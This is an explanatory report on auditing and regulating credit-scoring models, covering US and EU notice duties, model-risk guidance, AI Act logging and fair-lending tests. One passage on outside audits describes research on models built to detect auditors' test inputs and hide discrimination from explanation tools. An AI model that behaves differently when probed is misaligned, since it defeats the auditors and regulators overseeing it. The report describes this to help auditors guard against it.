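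The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for all but the smallest online platforms. They may not target adverts by profiling people with sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and may not show adverts based on profiling to users they know to be children. They must also let viewers see the main parameters used to select them for an advert. This is close to an adverse action notice for marketing, except that it goes to the people the system selected rather than those it passed over. These duties don't cover adverts in a bank's own emails or app.

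Since November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive has required lenders to tell consumers when they present them with a personalised offer based on automated processing. The lender need not say what the offer would otherwise have been or which data changed it. Suppose a bank uses an uplift model and offers customer B a loan at 9 percent but leaves customer A with the standard 12 percent, because the model predicts that A would borrow anyway. The bank must tell B that the offer was personalised, but A may learn nothing, because the bank can say that A received the standard rate.

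The United States has no general equivalent. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data, but the law exempts insurers and financial institutions that are subject to federal financial-privacy law.

### Four hard cases

A prequalification page asks for a few details and shows which cards the visitor would probably get. As with the mortgage enquiry described earlier, this counts as an application if the lender evaluates the visitor's details and says that it would decline them, so a lender whose page says "We cannot offer you a card" would have to send a notice. If the page instead leaves out the cheapest card without saying so and shows a more expensive one, the lender probably would not have to send a notice, so the page's design can determine whether a person receives reasons.

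Steering raises a similar question. If a customer applies for a cheaper card and the lender offers a more expensive one instead, the lender has made a counteroffer and owes a refusal notice only if the customer turns it down. If a recommendation model leads the customer to apply for the more expensive card, there is no refusal. Federal mortgage rules bar loan originators from steering borrowers to a loan that pays the originator more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest, but cards have no matching rule. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB warned comparison sites that ranking products for their own financial gain could be an abusive practice. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) lists that circular among the withdrawn documents, along with a 2022 interpretation that brought many digital marketers under the agency's authority. The statutory ban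 on abusive practices remains.

An unrequested increase in a credit limit changes the terms of an existing account, although it looks like marketing. A US issuer must consider whether the cardholder can afford the minimum payments on the higher limit. It must give reasons if it refuses a customer's request for an increase, but not if its model never selects the customer for one. That unexplained decision could later cause another lender to refuse the customer. Our applicant would have been approved with higher limits, but the refusal notice would mention only "card utilisation". Cardholders count as applicants under ECOA, so an issuer may not withhold increases because of race or sex. The EU directive avoids the problem by prohibiting lenders from granting credit that the consumer did not request, and its preamble gives unilateral increases in card limits as an example.

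Even when a lender sets an advertising system to reach everyone, the system can also show credit offers unevenly. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click on a card advert, but other advertisers bid more for women's attention, so 1,000 views cost $12 for women and $8 for men. A budget of $960 buys 80,000 views by women or 120,000 by men. A system that maximises clicks will favour men, even though neither the lender nor the platform chose this.

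The US government made a similar argument about housing adverts on Facebook. In 2019 the company settled with civil-rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. The Justice Department sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022, alleging that its targeting tools and its delivery algorithm both discriminated. Meta settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to retire a tool that found audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers.

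Meta also had to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference between the two groups. The target for the end of 2023 was a difference within 10 percent for 91.7 percent of adverts by sex, and for 81 percent by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer checked the results. Meta later extended the system to job and credit adverts, but the settlement covered only housing and was due to end in June 2026.

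The settlement required Meta to achieve a measurable result, not to explain to anyone why they had not seen an advert. This suits a system that makes billions of small decisions. The legal basis for covering credit adverts is weaker, because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not credit cards, and under the new Regulation B an uneven audience does not count as discouragement.

### Whether the duties should extend to marketing

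The best argument for extending the duties to marketing is that lenders can otherwise avoid them by selecting people before they apply. Suppose a lender uses a default model to refuse 400 of 1,000 loan applicants, and each of the 400 receives reasons. If the lender instead uses the model to invite only the 600 who would pass, and nobody else hears of the loan, the same 400 people go without it and receive no reasons. They are also missing from the statistics on refusals. One commenter told the CFPB that lenders who want to discriminate have a reason to deter people early, because federal mortgage data include refusals but not people who never applied.

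Uplift models also raise a concern about consumer welfare. Lenders use them to target people who would not otherwise have borrowed and to reserve discounts for people who might go elsewhere. Loyal customers then pay more, and their credit files would not help them work out why.

But individual notices would suit marketing badly. Notifying everyone whom card issuers left out of their mailings would create a great deal of mail, most of it about products the recipients never wanted. Someone who misses an offer can often still apply. Leaving out people whom the lender would refuse also spares them a recorded inquiry, which would count against them on later applications. The true reason for leaving someone out might be "we expect you to buy at full price", which gives the customer nothing to correct, although it might prompt them to shop around.

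Extending the record-keeping duties would be easier to justify. The rules for prescreened offers already require lenders to keep their selection criteria, and legislators could apply the same rule to digital campaigns for credit. Lenders with uplift models could also report how many people in each group saw an offer and how much it changed their borrowing, because they have a randomly chosen set of people who received no offer. These records would not tell a person why they were left out. A right to ask why would make most sense where a model sets an existing customer's price or credit limit, because the lender already knows who they are and the decision has a definite cost.

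## What makes a model auditable

An auditor may be a bank's own reviewer, a supervisor's examiner or a court-appointed expert. To audit a credit model, the auditor must be able to find it in the lender's inventory, rebuild an applicant's inputs as they stood on the decision date, rerun the model version used that day, see who approved it and why, and test it on new cases. Most of this depends on what the lender recorded and kept, and much less on the type of model.

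### An audit of the example refusal

Suppose the lender refused our applicant in March 2026 and an examiner looks into the case in September 2027. Since the refusal, the credit bureau has deleted the missed payment as an error, and the lender has replaced the model.

An examiner first has to establish which model made a decision. The lender's model inventory doesn't link models to individual applicants, so each application record has to include the model's version number.

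The examiner also needs the original inputs. The lender applied its rule correctly, but to wrong data from the bureau. If the examiner runs the old formula on today's credit file, the estimate is 8.8 percent, and the lender seems to have refused someone who passed its own test. Only a copy of the file as it arrived in March 2026 can show whether the error was the bureau's or the lender's.

The raw file may not be enough either, because the lender's code turns it into the four inputs. Suppose the applicant owed $2,700 on ordinary cards with limits of $3,000 and also had an unused store card with a limit of $2,000. If the code counts the store card, utilisation drops from 90 percent to 54 percent, the estimate falls to 9.4 percent and the applicant passes. The examiner therefore needs the code, or at least the exact definition, that applied on the day.

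Rounding can also remove information an auditor needs from a record. With 57 percent utilisation, this applicant's estimate would be 9.98 percent, and with 58 percent it would be 10.16 percent. The lender would approve the applicant in the first case and refuse them in the second, but a log that rounds estimates to whole percentages would show 10 for both.

The examiner also has to check the notice. The earlier comparison of baselines showed that a short credit history could rank second or last among the reasons for this refusal, depending on who else had applied. An examiner who used the 2027 averages might wrongly conclude that the lender gave false reasons.

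| Step | Records the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Find the model | Inventory entry with purpose, owner and dates in use; version number on the application record |
| Rebuild the inputs | Dated copy of the credit file; code that calculated the four inputs |
| Rerun the model | Coefficients or model file, software version, cutoff, unrounded output |
| Review the approval | Validation report, objections and replies, sign-off, reasons for the 10 percent cutoff, any override by staff |
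| Check the notice | Copy of the notice, ranking method, baseline values then in force |
| Test on new cases | Working copy of the model, past predictions, later repayment records |

Lenders may delete some of these records before an applicant sues. Regulation B's 25-month retention period covers the application and the recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, but the rule does not expressly mention the model version. In this case the period would end in April 2028, but an applicant has five years to sue under ECOA. A lender that kept only the legal minimum could therefore face a lawsuit in 2030 without the records it needs to explain its decision. Colorado's three-year rule shortens this gap but does not eliminate it.

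### Validation and effective challenge

From 2011 until April 2026, US bank supervisors judged models against guidance known as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The OCC (2011), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The guidance centered on "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching models on time has the wrong incentives, and one whose reports nobody has to answer lacks influence. The OCC suggested looking for cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use. An outsider can check for such cases without knowing statistics.

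The 2011 text divided validation into three parts, the first of which was conceptual soundness. Validators review the model's design, the choice of data and inputs, and the evidence behind each. They would ask why the example formula ignores income and why it gives the same weight to every percent of utilisation. They also vary the inputs to see how the output changes. In the earlier boosted-tree example, the estimate for an applicant with a missed payment and four inquiries rises from 7.6 percent at 79 percent utilisation to 18.2 percent at 81. A validator can find that jump without reading the trees, but only by varying utilisation for applicants who have missed a payment. The OCC recommended changing several inputs at once for this reason.

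Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a lender made 2,000 loans with an average estimated default risk of 5 percent, it should expect about 100 defaults. The number would usually fall between 80 and 120 if borrowers default independently of one another, so 130 would call for an investigation. The model might be wrong, or the economy might have worsened for everyone. For a fair test, the lender has to use loans from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

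This kind of test can't check the model's estimates for applicants refused for being above the cutoff, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Overrides, cases where staff reverse the model's decision, give a little evidence, and the OCC asked banks to analyse them. Suppose loan officers approved 200 applicants above the cutoff with an average estimated default risk of 12 percent, and only 12 of them defaulted, half the expected number. The estimates may be too high in that range, or the officers may have noticed something the model lacks. The OCC treated a consistent improvement from overrides as a sign that the model needs revision. But officers choose the applicants who look best to them, so the result is weak evidence about the applicants they refused.

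The remaining part of validation, ongoing monitoring, checks that the bank still uses the model as intended and that the model still fits the bank's customers. Under the 2011 text, this included benchmarking, or comparing the model with another, such as a credit bureau's score. The OCC warned against being too reassured by a close match. Two models trained on accepted applicants could agree closely and make the same error about people whom lenders usually refuse.

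Banks had to validate bought models too. If the vendor withheld its code, the OCC expected the bank to rely more on varying the inputs, benchmarking, and checking the model against its own customers' outcomes. A bank can also send the vendor the same test files every month. If the scores change without an announced new version, the bank knows that something in the system changed. The bank still needs the vendor's help to rerun an old decision, so the contract should require the vendor to keep retired versions.

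### The new guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but is shorter and leaves more decisions to each bank.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model and its use |
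| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate", for example to support continuity and repairs |
| Changes to code | Logged and open to audit | No counterpart |
| Conceptual soundness | Design, assumptions and inputs, compared with alternatives | The same broad aim, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |
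| Use before validation | Possible if validation is not feasible, with the reason documented | Possible, for example when the business need is urgent, with attention to limits and controls |

Several of these changes matter to the September 2027 examiner, who is investigating a retired model. The 2011 text covered recently retired models and the logging of code changes, but the 2026 text mentions neither. A careful bank will still follow both practices, because the duties in Regulation B have not changed.

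The new sentence on interpretability measures and benchmarking reflects a real difficulty. No economic theory predicts the shape of a model with hundreds of trees, so a validator can't check the model against theory. The two substitutes give a bank different information. A bank that only benchmarked its boosted trees against an old scorecard might learn that they rank applicants similarly, but not which inputs drive a refusal, which it would need to know to write an accurate notice. A bank that relied on Shapley values would learn something about the inputs, but it would also have to test the explanation method, because the tools in the FinRegLab and Stanford study often identified different inputs.

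The definition of a model has also narrowed slightly. It covers "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A lender might argue that a four-input formula is simple arithmetic, but that argument would be weak if the coefficients came from a regression. A list of refusal rules that managers wrote from experience probably does fall outside the definition, even though it can turn away as many people as a model does.

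The guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The two wordings differ less than they appear to, because the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model management. Before 2026, an OCC rule reposted by CustomsMobile already restrained examiners from criticising banks for departing from guidance. But according to Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law, so the practical change could be considerable. An examiner who finds that a bank cannot reconstruct a refusal now has to connect the missing record to a legal duty or a danger to the bank.

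In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

### Smaller banks and generative AI

The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks fall under it only if they have significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which was dated but was the only document in the group specifically about credit scores.

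State supervisors may fill part of the gap. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the supervisors' umbrella group published in September 2026 a set of questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI, and that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Most nonbank lenders have no federal bank examiner, and this guidance reaches them only through the banks they work with, if at all.

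The April guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies promised a request for information about banks' use of both "in the near future". They had asked similar questions in March 2021 (Reg Report, *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention*, 2021). The new request was still only planned when The Daily Record (2026) covered it on 12 June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. An OCC report from the spring, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), lists a lack of explainability among the difficulties of advanced AI, along with validation methods that the industry is still working out.

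On 4 November the OCC announced *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework for its examiners whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. The framework advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Documentation and auditability form one of the framework's 16 components. The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

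The uses the OCC names include credit decisions, but a footnote refers non-generative models to the April guidance. One loan application could therefore fall under both texts. If a language model estimated an applicant's income from bank statements and a boosted-tree model then used that figure, the November framework would mainly fit the language model and the April guidance the boosted-tree model. If the bank refused the loan, an examiner reconstructing the decision would need the statements, the language model's version and instructions, and above all the income figure it produced. The language model may give a different answer if the bank runs it again, so the stored figure is the only sure record of what the credit model received.

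### The AI Act's documents and logs

The EU's AI Act makes both kinds of record a legal duty for high-risk systems, including credit scoring from December 2027. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must write technical documentation before putting the system into use. The documentation describes the design choices, the training data and where they came from, the measures for human oversight, and the system's accuracy. It also includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must record later changes in the documentation and keep it available for ten years. A bank that builds its own scoring model is the provider, so it must do all this itself.

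The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it functioned. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page lists the purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. Reconstructing an individual refusal is not one of them. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not specify which data to log and leaves this to the risk assessment. It recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and training run. These identifiers would let an auditor reconstruct how a lender built its model, but not what data the model received about our applicant.

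A credit lender should probably read "trace" as including the inputs to each decision, since wrong inputs are an obvious risk in lending. However, the Act could be read to allow a less detailed log, because it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification.

Providers must keep logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the AI Act text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Financial institutions keep them as part of their financial-services records. Few loans default within six months, so a lender that deleted its logs then could not compare predictions with outcomes. Disputes can also last longer than that, and CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract took years to reach the Court of Justice. But data-protection law bars a controller from keeping personal data longer than it needs them. A lender can meet both requirements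 by setting a retention period that covers the default horizon and likely disputes, and recording its reasons.

Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, so normally nobody outside the lender checks any of this before launch. Authorities may later demand the documentation and the training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge conformity and other tests have proved insufficient.

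### Britain, Canada and capital models

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), set out five principles in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from weak models. SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which excludes many smaller lenders. The PRA asks each bank to make a named senior manager accountable and to consider applying the same controls to complex rule-based methods that strongly influence decisions. A long list of hand-written refusal rules would therefore get more attention under SS1/23 than under the US definition of a model. Banks may also consider interpretability when rating a model's complexity, so a black box would get a higher rating and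 closer review.

Canada's supervisor, OSFI, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must track each model from design to withdrawal. Unlike the US agencies, OSFI did not exclude generative AI, so a Canadian bank would list a language model that reads bank statements in the same inventory as its scorecard.

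European supervisors have more power over capital models. A bank needs permission to use its own default estimates in calculating how much capital it must hold, and again before it makes a material change. The law requires those estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". The ratings must also play an essential role in credit approval, so the standard affects lending decisions. The European Banking Authority has advised banks to avoid complexity that does not significantly improve prediction. Under the ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, banks may use machine learning if a model is adequately explainable and its performance justifies its complexity.

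This approach requires an explanation before a model is used, and a supervisor can refuse permission if the explanation is poor. It also discourages frequent retraining, because each material change requires another application. That makes old decisions easier to rerun but slows improvement. The AI Act, by contrast, treats a system that scores applicants as high-risk, but not one that only calculates capital. A bank that uses one model for both must satisfy both sets of rules.

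### Two common claims about auditability

Even a readable model can't be fully audited unless the lender records each applicant's inputs. Suppose the lender published the example formula but recorded only the estimate for each refused applicant, which was 17.7 percent for ours. An auditor could convert that into log-odds of −1.54 but could not recover the inputs. Our applicant had one missed payment, four inquiries and 24 months of history. Someone with the same utilisation, two missed payments, no inquiries and 44 months of history would get exactly the same estimate. A notice citing recent inquiries as a reason for refusal would be reasonable for the first person and false for the second, and the auditor could not tell which of them had applied.

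In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) observes that organisations with formally compliant controls often cannot reconstruct what happened when an automated system fails. He compared how many of a set of evidence requirements four kinds of system could meet. Rule engines could meet all of them, mixtures of rules and machine learning some, and classical machine learning very few, while the scheme failed altogether for AI agents. This gives some support to the common assumption that rule engines are easier to audit, since they can record the rule they applied. But Solozobov analysed designs and did not test working systems. A lender that discarded a rule engine's inputs would still be unable to reconstruct the engine's decisions.

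An examiner can audit a black-box model without understanding how its trees produce an estimate. Comparing predictions with defaults requires only the stored estimates and the repayment records. With a working copy of the model, the examiner can also add one credit inquiry to each of 10,000 stored applications and count how often the estimated risk falls.

Testing a model's outputs covers only the cases the examiner tries. If the examiner finds no fault in 1,000 randomly chosen applications, they can be about 95 percent confident that faults affect fewer than 0.3 percent of applicants. For a lender with a million applications a year, that could still be almost 3,000 people. A validator can find some faults that sampling would miss by reading the model itself, if it is simple enough to read, and checking for errors such as a coefficient with the wrong sign. Monotonic constraints offer similar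 certainty for a boosted-tree model, but only about the direction of each constrained input's effect.

### What outsiders can establish

Applicants, journalists and consumer groups usually have far less access than an examiner. An applicant sees one decision and one explanation, and the lender controls both. CK, for example, needed a court to find out that her explanation described the wrong assessment. Le Merrer and Trédan showed in a 2020 paper on remote explainability that no single explanation can prove that a service is honest. A lender could refuse our applicant because of their postcode and blame the missed payment. The applicant could not detect this alone, but two people with identical credit files might if they received different decisions and compared them. Le Merrer and Trédan found that the chance of spotting such contradictions was low in practical settings.

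A model is easier to audit if the auditor can submit test cases, but it may have been built to detect them and behave differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that first classified each record as real or as one of the altered copies that explanation tools create. The models discriminated on real records but not on the copies, so the tools often failed to reveal the discrimination. An examiner can guard against this by rerunning real past applications and comparing the results with the lender's recorded decisions, but an outsider who can only submit invented applications cannot.

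In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that, besides querying a system, auditors need to see its internal workings and related material, such as the training data and the developer's own test results. They are mainly concerned with large neural networks, where a harmful response to some unusual input is hard to find by trial. A credit model with 30 numerical inputs is easier to probe from outside. But no amount of querying can answer some of the questions above, such as who approved the 10 percent cutoff, whether a validator objected to the missing income, or whether the training data included people the lender had refused.

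Even an auditor with full access may not know whether the model under review is the one the lender used. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, proposes a cryptographic remedy. When the lender puts a model into use, it computes a short digital fingerprint from the model file and deposits it with its supervisor. If the lender later changes even one coefficient, the fingerprint no longer matches. The lender has to mix a secret random string into the file first, or a competitor could guess round coefficients like those in the example formula until one set produced the right fingerprint. The deposit alone doesn't prove that the lender ran that model on a given applicant, so the paper also suggests a mathematical proof that a decision came from the deposited rule, which an outsider can verify without seeing the rule.

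## Testing a credit model for discrimination

An auditor with a lender's records and a working copy of its model can also test whether the model produces worse outcomes for some groups than for others. The auditor needs the decisions on many applicants and a way to tell which group each belongs to. US mortgage lenders record race and ethnicity, but Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about them on other loans, so testers estimate them from surnames and neighbourhoods. Mistakes in those estimates can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

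### Four terms

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. ECOA prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer-credit rights. A model that uses race as an input is the clearest example. Age is a partial exception, because a lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system that doesn't count old age against the applicant.

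Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention protected groups produces unequal outcomes between them. Until July 2026, the commentary on Regulation B stated that such a rule could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means that had less disparate impact. A less discriminatory alternative is a model that would meet the need about as well with smaller gaps between groups.

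A proxy is a neutral-looking input that stands in for a protected characteristic. Suppose 4 percent of borrowers in group A default and 8 percent in group B, whatever their postcode. If group B makes up 90 percent of borrowers in some postcodes and 10 percent in the others, with group A making up the rest, the default rates will be 7.6 percent and 4.4 percent. Postcode then predicts default only because it reveals the group. An input that also predicted default within each group would be harder to call a pure proxy, even if it widened the gap in approvals.

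### The adverse impact ratio

If a lender approves 45 percent of applicants in one group and 60 percent in another, the adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Testers often compare this figure with 0.8, a threshold from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In those guidelines, the agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They meant this as a rule of thumb, and Regulation B sets no numerical threshold.

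If a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.75. With only 40 applicants in each group, the 15-point gap has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. With 100,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60 and 55 percent, the ratio is a comfortable 0.92, but the gap is almost certainly real and means 5,000 more refusals in the second group. Approval rates of 98 and 90 percent also give a ratio of 0.92, although the lender refuses the second group five times as often.

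The ratio also doesn't account for differences in credit risk, and it depends on who applies. A lender whose marketing reached only the strongest candidates in one group would improve its ratio without changing its model. Neither a ratio of 0.75 nor one of 0.85 therefore settles whether there was a violation. The ratio is more useful for deciding when to look for a better model.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

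The search for a less discriminatory model relies on Rudin's point, made in her case for readable models, that many different models can come close to the best achievable accuracy. Models with similar accuracy may still have different gaps between groups. The tester trains many candidates by dropping or replacing inputs, changing the training settings, or adding a penalty for the gap between groups. The penalty requires data on group membership during training, but the finished model can score applicants without that data.

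The tester then measures each candidate model's accuracy and approval rates on applications not used in training. In this invented example, each model's cutoff gives the same expected default rate among approved borrowers.

| Model | AUC | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.742 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.741 | 60% | 49% | 0.82 |
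| Alternative 2 | 0.738 | 59% | 51% | 0.86 |
| Alternative 3 | 0.725 | 58% | 54% | 0.93 |

With 10,000 applicants in group B, alternative 1 would approve 400 more of them, with almost no loss of accuracy and no fewer approvals in group A. A lender would struggle to justify keeping its current model instead. Alternative 3 is clearly less accurate, so rejecting it would be easier to defend. Alternative 2 is harder to judge because it would approve 600 more people in group B but 100 fewer in group A, and the loss of accuracy is small but may be real. Whatever the lender decides, it should record the candidate models, the test data and its reasons.

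Part of the best candidate's advantage may be due to luck. With 2,000 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a tester who picks the best of several hundred models will tend to pick one whose errors were favourable. Testing the chosen model again on fresh data guards against this.

In their January 2025 supervisory findings, CFPB examiners reported that they had used open-source tools to look for alternatives to card lenders' models, and had found potential ones with smaller gaps between groups and reasonably similar accuracy.

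### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an online lender, uses machine learning to assess borrowers for itself and its partner banks, and has used applicants' education as an input. In early 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more for a five-year Upstart loan than a similar graduate of New York University.

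That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an outside monitor. The firm would look for adverse impact and then for alternatives that kept the model's predictive power (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). In a 2020 letter, the CFPB also required Upstart to check for adverse impact, compare accuracy between groups and research less discriminatory models.

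Relman Colfax, the monitor, published four reports, starting with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). In the second, published in November 2021, it found statistically and practically significant gaps in approval between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. Relman Colfax did not adjust the gaps for creditworthiness and stressed that they did not prove a violation, but under its method they triggered a search for alternatives.

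In September 2022 the monitor, Relman Colfax, identified what it thought would probably have been a viable alternative with smaller gaps for Black applicants. Upstart had updated its model by then, so Relman Colfax recommended that the company apply the search method to the new model instead of adopting that alternative.

Upstart accepted almost all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides could not agree on when an alternative model performs well enough. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI*, Upstart rejected the monitor's alternative as unacceptably less accurate. The company offered its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce the gaps, but the monitor did not validate that claim.

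Relman Colfax, the monitor, argued in its final report of March 2024 that a comparison of models should allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the firm's concern about tests that require an alternative model to exactly match the current one on a chosen measure.

Suppose the invented models above were tested on 10,000 loans with 1,000 defaults. An AUC of 0.742 would have a standard error of about 0.009, more than twice the difference between it and alternative 2's 0.738. The difference is more certain than either AUC, because both models score the same borrowers and their sampling errors are correlated. If that correlation were 0.95, the difference of 0.004 would have a standard error of 0.003, which is still too large to show that alternative 2 is worse.

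The monitor has the better argument on the narrow question. If two models were truly equal in accuracy, chance would make the alternative score lower about half the time, so requiring exact equality would reject many good alternatives. Upstart's worry is still reasonable, because a small loss of accuracy can be expensive over many loans, and a small test set makes it easy for an alternative to fall "within the margin of error." The parties could have reduced the dispute by agreeing in advance on the largest dollar loss they would accept.

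Upstart responded to the earlier findings by saying that gaps for Black applicants exist across the industry and reflect decades of inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart showing that its model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, at average rates 16 percent lower. Both sides could be right, because a model can be more inclusive than an old scorecard and still have larger gaps than necessary.

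### The CFPB's new reading of ECOA

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. A presidential order of April 2025 directed agencies to abandon the concept as far as possible, and that November the CFPB proposed removing it from the regulation. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Neutral criteria are illegal only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or harm people with a protected characteristic.

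The Bureau mainly argues that the text of ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, largely because the Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to an effect. ECOA only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic. The 1977 regulation relied on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report in which the committee told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Bureau concluded that such reports cannot add a kind of liability that the statute's text doesn't contain.

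The Bureau also argued that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, or to avoid innovations that would expand credit, and that this raises constitutional problems. Opponents replied that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders doing so, and that approving one borrower does not take a place from another, unlike admitting a student to a university.

The critics' best textual argument also comes from the 2015 decision. The part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that this part sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. That difference is real, but the Bureau concedes that the Court barely explained the part of its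 decision about mortgage lending, so a judge could reasonably read it either way.

Critics also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replies that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent. Neither reading settles much, because a lender can also break ECOA by accidentally sending a refusal notice late.

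The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* calls it implausible that regulators and courts misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) for 50 years. But few appeals courts have closely examined whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the Bureau's count, two assumed that it does without deciding, and two accepted that it does with little analysis. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) adds that none has definitively ruled it out. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a plaintiff can still ask a judge to reject the Bureau's new reading.

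The two lawsuits described earlier contest the rule, and neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. In the first, where Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers, the complaint challenges the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis and the 32-day comment period. The GAO, Congress's watchdog, noted that the Bureau lacked data to quantify the savings it expected for lenders. The first suit did not request a temporary halt, so the rule remains in force. If a court strikes it down, ECOA's good-faith defence may still protect many decisions that lenders made in the meantime.

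### What still applies

A lender that finds a gap between groups but keeps the model because it predicts well may not violate the remaining ban on intentional discrimination, since the lender did not necessarily intend the gap. Commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to test their own decisions. The Bureau declined to add that guidance, although the law firm Husch Blackwell reads the rule as a signal that lenders may do so.

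The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, but not in ordinary card, car or personal loans. In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. The repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's decision. Federal enforcement has since shrunk further. In August, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped bringing such claims.

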